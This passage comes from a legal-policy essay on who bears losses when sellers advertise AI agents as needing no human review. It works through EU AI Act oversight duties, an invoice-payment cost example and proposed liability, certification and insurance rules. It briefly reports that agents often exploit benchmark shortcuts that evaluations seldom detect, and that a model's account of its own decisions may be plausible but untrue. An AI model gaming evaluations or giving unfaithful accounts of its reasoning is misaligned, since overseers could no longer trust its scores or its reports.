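The Act's oversight duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. Under Article 26, as Reed and colleagues summarise it, deployers must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data they put in, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Most of these are duties to take care, so a deployer can meet them and still cause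 harm, but Reed and colleagues consider the duty to suspend absolute.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Once the duties apply, a seller could hardly advertise a high-risk system as needing no human oversight, because a customer who relied on that claim and left it unsupervised would break the law, and a system that nobody could oversee would be illegal to sell. But the Act doesn't expressly ban the claim, so a regulator might have to use the ordinary rules on misleading advertising. A seller could probably still say that nobody needs to approve each decision, because for most high-risk systems the Act requires only that somebody competent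 can supervise and step in. Buyers could easily take that to mean the system needs no oversight.

These articles don't help the camping shop, because ordering stock and answering questions about heaters aren't high-risk uses. The agent's seller can keep advertising "no review" without breaching them.

### Losses that stay with the user

The shop faces several kinds of loss, and the law treats them very differently. The table applies to an EU shop with an agent covered by the new directive and a contract with the usual exclusions.

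| Loss | Who answers first | What the seller might owe |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's injury (€60,000) | The shop or its insurer | All of it, if the customer proves a defect |
| Unwanted heaters (€8,000 after resale) | The shop | At most €2,400, if the shop has a valid claim |
| Profit on the electric heaters it couldn't sell | The shop | Usually nothing, because contracts exclude lost profits |
| Business records the agent deletes | The shop | Often nothing, because contracts exclude lost data |
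| Refund to a customer misled about a price, as in Moffatt | The shop | At most whatever remains of the €2,400 |
| Fine for misusing personal data | The shop | Probably nothing |

The shop is therefore most exposed to losses that involve only money or business data. Product liability law developed to deal with injuries and damaged property, the kinds of harm that cars and heaters cause. Agents that do office work mostly handle payments, records and messages, so the user will usually bear the losses they cause. If the agent misled a customer about a price and the shop then went bankrupt, the customer could also be left with a loss, because she would have no contract with the agent's seller and no claim under the directive.

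The owner could have limited some of these losses by requiring approval for any order above €1,000, but the seller had said nobody needed to check.

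## Rules for sellers who say review is unnecessary

No country appears to have a specific rule on what sellers owe when they tell customers that nobody needs to check an AI agent's work. Legislators could choose from several rules, most of them familiar from cars or medicine. A numerical example shows what incentives each rule would give sellers and buyers.

### When skipping review makes sense

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent gets 0.2% of them wrong, and each error costs $400, perhaps because it pays a bill twice and can't get all the money back. The expected monthly loss is:

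10,000 × 0.002 × $400 = $8,000

Checking every invoice by hand would cost $15,000 a month and save $5,600 by catching 70% of the errors. The company should skip the review, and a seller who says so is giving good advice.

Now suppose each invoice also carries a 1 in 50,000 chance that the agent sends $500,000 to a fraudster. That adds:

10,000 ÷ 50,000 × $500,000 = $100,000 a month

If review catches 70% of these losses too, it now saves $75,600 for the same $15,000, and the seller's advice is terrible.

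The company will struggle to find this out by itself. A large loss happens about once every five months, so a company that tries the agent for three months has a 55% chance of seeing only the small errors. A seller with 1,000 such customers would see about 200 large losses a month.

Review stops paying for itself only if the large loss is rarer than about 1 in 370,000 invoices. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 1.1 million invoices without a large loss. One customer would need more than nine years to process that many, but the seller's 1,000 customers together would do it in less than four days. The seller can therefore test the claim that no review is needed, while the buyer usually can't. That is a good reason to make the seller pay when the claim is false.

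The company could review only some of its invoices. If all the large losses come from the 200 biggest, checking those at $20 each would cost $4,000 a month and save $70,000.

### Liability for the missing review

One possible rule would make a seller who says review is unnecessary liable as if it had reviewed the work itself. The seller would pay for errors that a competent reviewer would have caught, and the buyer would bear the cost of other errors. The table compares this rule with other arrangements. It leaves out price changes and the small sums a seller might owe under a typical liability cap.

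| Arrangement | Who reviews | Buyer's monthly cost | Seller's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contract; buyer believes the seller | Nobody | $108,000 | $0 |
| Usual contract; buyer knows about the large losses | Buyer | $47,400 | $0 |
| Seller liable for what a reviewer would have caught | Seller | $32,400 | $15,000 |
| Seller liable for every error | Seller | $0 | $47,400 |

Under this rule the seller does the review, because otherwise it would owe $75,600. It will add the cost of review to its price, so the buyer sees the full cost of running the agent. If the seller pays for every error instead, the buyer has no financial reason to keep its supplier list accurate or set a payment limit.

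The seller could also limit the claim, for example to invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers, much as a Level 3 car has operating limits. If only the small errors occur within those limits, the seller would owe $5,600 a month. It would pay that rather than $15,000 for review, so nobody would review those invoices, which is the sensible outcome.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this rule for agents, but the American Medical Association's policy on autonomous medical AI is similar. For cars, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have argued that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should be liable for any breach. A victim could then point to bad driving, such as running a red light, without having to find the software fault. If an agent paid invoices, a court would ask whether a careful bookkeeper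 would have sent $500,000 to a new bank account without phoning the supplier. Reed and colleagues favour a similar standard for regulated firms, under which an agent should do at least as well as a human in the same situation, partly because people in the same profession can judge whether it did.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat any "material, positive statement" about an AI product as an express warranty. The developer would be liable if the product didn't match the statement and this caused harm, including financial harm, even if the victim hadn't relied on the statement. But a seller could reply that "no review needed" never promised an agent without errors. The competent-reviewer standard would settle what such a claim does promise, which the bill leaves open.

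The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to cover companies, but its list of who may sue includes only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. The company with the invoices might have no claim unless Congress fixed this gap.

Deciding what an imaginary reviewer would have caught is much like what courts do whenever they judge an accountant's work. A seller could object that it is guesswork, and for a $400 error it often will be. But large losses, which people are more likely to sue over, often follow clearer warning signs, such as a change of bank details.

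### Protected terms for agents

Legislators could copy Britain's protected terms and let sellers use certain words only for approved products, but the words would be hard to choose. Lassiter and Bent found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. They note that OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own process. Without a settled meaning for "agent", a ban on "autonomous agent" would cover a lot of harmless technical writing, and sellers could switch to "hands-off" or "on autopilot".

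It would be better to protect statements about what the user may stop doing, such as "no review needed" or "no human in the loop", because they mean roughly the same thing whatever the technology. Rules could use the scale of user roles that Feng and colleagues propose and require a seller to state whether its product makes the customer an approver or only an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency stop but can't otherwise step in.

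In the United States, a ban on even true statements would probably face a free-speech challenge. A rule that allowed the claim once sellers had evidence for it would be easier to defend. Banning listed words also doesn't compensate anyone, so the company that lost $500,000 would still need one of the other rules.

### Certification before the claim

Someone would have to decide which products sellers could describe as needing no review. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", which sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a document with evidence of how the agent involves its users. That body runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes. The issuer could be a government institute, a nonprofit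 such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

The proposed test starts with no human help. If the agent reaches a set success rate on every main task, it counts as fully autonomous. If it doesn't, a person helps, first by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until the agent succeeds. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs, which is close to what someone wants to know when deciding whether to skip review.

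An agent with a high success rate can still make the errors that matter most, though. The invoice agent succeeds more than 99.7% of the time and would meet almost any threshold, yet about 93% of its expected losses come from payments that a test of 10,000 invoices would probably miss. Lassiter and Bent also report that agents often exploit shortcuts to score well on benchmarks, and that evaluations seldom detect this. A certificate should therefore be based partly on records from real customers, with people reviewing the work at first and reducing their review in stages, as Utah planned for prescription renewals.

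Software also changes much faster than certifiers work. Under the proposal, a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, although minor updates could qualify for a quicker renewal. An agent that gains new abilities every month might never hold a current certificate. This objection is serious for general-purpose agents but weaker if the certificate covers only a narrow task, such as paying existing suppliers, and the seller can keep that part of the product stable.

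*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues for mandatory certification of robots, with requirements that vary with the risk, so that a toy wouldn't need the same tests as a driverless limousine. Applied to agents, that would mean strict tests for software that moves money and few or none for software that drafts emails.

### A proper request to take over

The law could define what counts as an agent's request for a person to step in. Most office agents can wait for an answer, so the rule for them could treat silence as a refusal. An agent would not make a payment, for example, until someone approved it, and the user would not be to blame for failing to answer.

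A request for approval should shift responsibility to the user only if it includes the facts a reasonable person would need, because people approved many unsafe actions in the experiments with uninformative prompts. For example, "Approve payment to Smith Ltd?" shouldn't shift responsibility if the agent has information that Smith Ltd's bank details changed yesterday.

Sellers might respond by making their agents ask for approval of everything. If the agent flagged 3,000 of the 10,000 invoices and each took two minutes to check, the reviewer would need 100 hours a month and would probably stop reading them. Regulators could address this by requiring sellers to publish how often their agents ask and how often users say no. A seller whose agent asks thousands of times a month shouldn't be able to advertise it as needing no review.

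The agent also has to recognise when to ask, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions are consequential. Fixed limits avoid this problem. A bank can require a person's approval for any payment above $50,000, regardless of how the agent classifies it. Requiring approval does little good for jobs that can't wait for an answer, such as blocking a cyberattack.

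### Records of who decided what

Any of these rules could lead to disputes about whether the agent, the user or a software update caused the loss. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that record what the sensors detected and, if possible, the system's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. An office agent's log could record its instructions, the software version, the settings, each action, and what any human approver saw on the screen.

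Experts disagree about how useful an agent's written reasoning is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that companies should preserve that reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its own decision may be plausible without necessarily being true. Keeping the reasoning as a clue makes sense, but courts should rely mainly on the record of actions and approvals.

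Detailed logs also contain private information and are another target for hackers. EU laws differ on how long companies must keep them. According to Perlo and colleagues, the machinery rules require a year for data about safety decisions, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. For invoices, a year seems like the minimum, because a company may not discover a wrong payment until its annual audit.

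Companies might also record less if their records could be used to sue them. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure. Some protection for voluntary safety reports is reasonable, since regulators learn from them. But easing liability for a loss would leave the victim to bear that loss for the sake of disclosure. It would be fairer to presume that the agent was at fault if the seller can't produce the log, much as the EU's new product liability rules presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence.

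### Compulsory insurance

A seller can owe more than it can pay. Most countries require car owners to carry insurance for the same reason, and legislators could require it of companies that sell agents able to move money or delete data. The seller is a better party to insure than the customer because it can see the failure rate across all its customers. A customer with a valid claim could then collect from the insurer even if the seller went bankrupt.

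Insurers may refuse to cover the product, in which case making insurance compulsory would effectively ban it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the American government should intervene to help a proper insurance market develop. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) describes growing uncertainty over coverage as legislatures pass more AI laws.

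The hardest problem is that many agents can fail together. Drivers mostly crash independently, so an insurer can predict next year's claims fairly well. But Reed and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models may behave the same way without coordinating. If a bad update caused a $500,000 loss at each of the seller's 1,000 customers, the insurer would face claims of $500 million at once.

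A modest compulsory minimum would limit this risk. If the minimum were $100,000 per customer, the same update would cost the insurer at most $100 million, and customers who wanted more cover could buy it. The minimum would pay only a fifth of the large loss in the example. But if the agent cost $2,000 a month, that would still be more than four times what a customer could recover under a cap of twelve months' fees.

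### No contracting out of a public claim

Liability rules achieve little if sellers can opt out of them in their terms of service. The AI LEAD Act would forbid contract language that waives rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the product causes. The ban would cover contracts with businesses that use AI as well as the terms consumers click through, and courts couldn't enforce a clause that violated it.

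Sellers can fairly reply that businesses should be free to agree on who bears a loss, and that some customers would choose a cheap agent with a low cap on liability. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for such agreements, but courts would probably need years of lawsuits to establish what counts as reasonable.

A narrower rule would let sellers limit their liability as long as they didn't contradict their own advertising. A seller that advertises "no review needed" couldn't require review in its contract. If it capped its liability at $24,000, it would have to state the cap beside that claim. Buyers could then compare the cap with what they could lose, and a competitor with more confidence in its agent could advertise a higher one.

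### Where the American bills stand

None of the American proposals has become law. The AI LEAD Act has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025. Among the selected AI bills in Congress that it tracks, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted by August, a law on intimate images published without consent. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

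Under the AI LEAD Act, a judge would have to dismiss a business that uses AI from a case if the developer is in court and can pay, unless the business substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Merely failing to supervise the product is not an exception, so the bill gives businesses little reason to check it, though state negligence law might. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the business can be held liable in its place. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed. Companies that set their prices under the old law would have good reason to object, and National Law Review describes the retroactivity as a potential fairness problem.

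The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead give developers immunity for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as accountants or doctors, use them to serve clients. The developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and explain its known weaknesses to professionals. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or knowing misrepresentation. The bill's proposed start date, 1 December 2025, passed without a vote to enact it.

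Newer proposals would mostly expand liability. In September 2026, Hawley announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so his bill could help the invoice company less than the AI LEAD Act would. At the hearing where Hobbhahn testified, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reports. Most of the Republicans there were more worried about falling behind China. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

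Congress could also block state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Depending on its final wording, such a law might affect measures like California's ban on blaming harm on an AI's autonomy.

### Where agents differ from cars

Many of these rules come from cars, and agents differ from cars in ways that could make the rules work badly.

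Reed and colleagues note that regulators test autonomous machines for a specific activity, while companies adapt general-purpose agents to many different ones. A car has one main job, and most people can recognise when it does that job badly, but the same agent might pay invoices in one company and negotiate with suppliers in another. Regulators would therefore have to apply the rules to claims about particular tasks. They could test a claim like "No review needed for invoices under $10,000", but "fully autonomous digital worker" is too vague to test.

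No agreed test exists even for particular tasks. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping covers how a car must handle a stopped vehicle or a load falling off a lorry, and nobody has an equivalent list for bookkeeping. But testing bookkeeping puts nobody in danger, because a second person can check the same invoices and count the errors.

It is also harder to determine who is responsible. One company may train the model, a second may turn it into an invoice agent, and a third may connect it to the customer's bank. Reed and colleagues observe that each knows things the others don't. The developer may know how the model tends to fail but not that a customer will let it move money. Britain solves this problem for cars by naming one company, the authorised self-driving entity. Perlo and colleagues suggest defining a similar role for robots, but concede that it was easier to create for cars,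 which already had an established regulatory system. For agents, the obvious choice is the company that said review was unnecessary. It could then use its own contracts to recover money from the model's developer.

That may be difficult for a small seller dealing with a giant supplier, but regulators can help. Britain's financial regulator requires banks to get certain promises from the companies that run their computer systems, and Reed and colleagues report that these companies responded by offering special terms for financial firms.

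Customers also reconfigure agents far more than drivers modify cars. They rewrite instructions, connect new accounts and switch off approvals. The seller shouldn't pay if a customer removes a payment limit against clear advice, but it should expect customers to use the settings it offers. Similarly, the AI LEAD Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated.

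Finally, agents mostly cause financial losses, which courts are more reluctant to make strangers pay for than injuries, partly because businesses can protect themselves by contract. That works badly if the buyer can't discover the risk and the seller writes the contract. But unlike a broken leg, a financial loss can sometimes be undone. A rule that held large payments for a day would give the company time to notice a fraud.

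### The incentive to call everything supervised

The main argument against making sellers pay for "no review" claims is that they will stop making the claims without changing the products. A seller could label the same invoice agent "supervised" and tell customers to check every payment. Most months nothing terrible would happen, so reviewers would become careless. If the reviewer caught only 20% of errors, the company would spend $15,000 a month on review and still lose $86,400. It would also get the blame, because the instructions said to check.

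Some evidence supports this worry. Fin's contract already requires the kind of checking that its advertising suggests is unnecessary. The carmakers' retreat from Level 3 is weaker evidence, since cost and demand seem to explain it better. People are also poor supervisors of reliable automation, so a product labeled "supervised" can get almost no supervision.

The RISE Act would strengthen the incentive. According to Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), professionals would keep the duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice. This is reasonable for an accountant who uses AI to draft one tax opinion. But if the accountant's firm runs the invoice agent for its clients, the seller could be immune while the accountant was responsible for 10,000 payments a month that nobody could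 check properly.

Unnecessary supervision is also expensive. In the version of the example without the large losses, a customer who obeyed a "supervised" label would spend $15,000 a month to save $5,600. Across 1,000 customers, that would waste $9.4 million a month.

Sellers still have a reason to make honest claims, because buyers will pay for them. A cautious buyer who can't rule out large losses will review everything. A seller who knows from its records that the large losses don't happen could accept liability for the missing review, expect to pay $5,600 a month, and charge an extra $10,000. The buyer would save $15,000 on review, so both would be better off. A seller whose agent does cause large losses would owe $75,600, so it would have to do the review itself or drop the claim. Liability therefore discourages false claims much more than true ones, but a dishonest seller could still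 use the "supervised" label instead.

Used alone, protected terms and certification make this problem worse because they add costs only for sellers who claim that review is unnecessary. Liability for the missing review has the same weakness if it depends on the seller using particular words. A court should look at the whole offer, including the price and the design. For example, an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month and replaces the only bookkeeper isn't supervised in any useful sense, however the seller labels it.

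Rules that apply to every agent, supervised or not, reduce a seller's incentive to label an agent "supervised". If all sellers of payment agents must carry the same minimum insurance, a seller can't avoid the premium by changing the label, although an insurer might charge less where supervision demonstrably works. The standard for takeover requests also helps if it covers every approval prompt, because a seller then can't shift blame to users by showing them an uninformative prompt. The ban on contradicting a public claim stops sellers from advertising that an agent needs no review while requiring review in the small print, but it doesn't affect a seller who says "supervised" everywhere.

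Another useful provision of the AI LEAD Act makes developers liable for products that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them in a foreseeable way, and careless review is very foreseeable. A court might hesitate to call an invoice agent "dangerous" when only money is at stake, so Congress would need to clarify that the provision also covers financial losses.

Records are probably the best evidence that a label is false. If a seller's logs show that customers approve most payments within two seconds, the seller knows that nobody is reviewing them. Tesla similarly had records of George McGee's 23 lockouts before he crashed. The law could require a seller with such records to slow approvals, limit the size of payments or accept liability as if it had told customers not to review payments. The seller would then have a reason to measure whether supervision works, provided the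 law also penalised it for failing to check.
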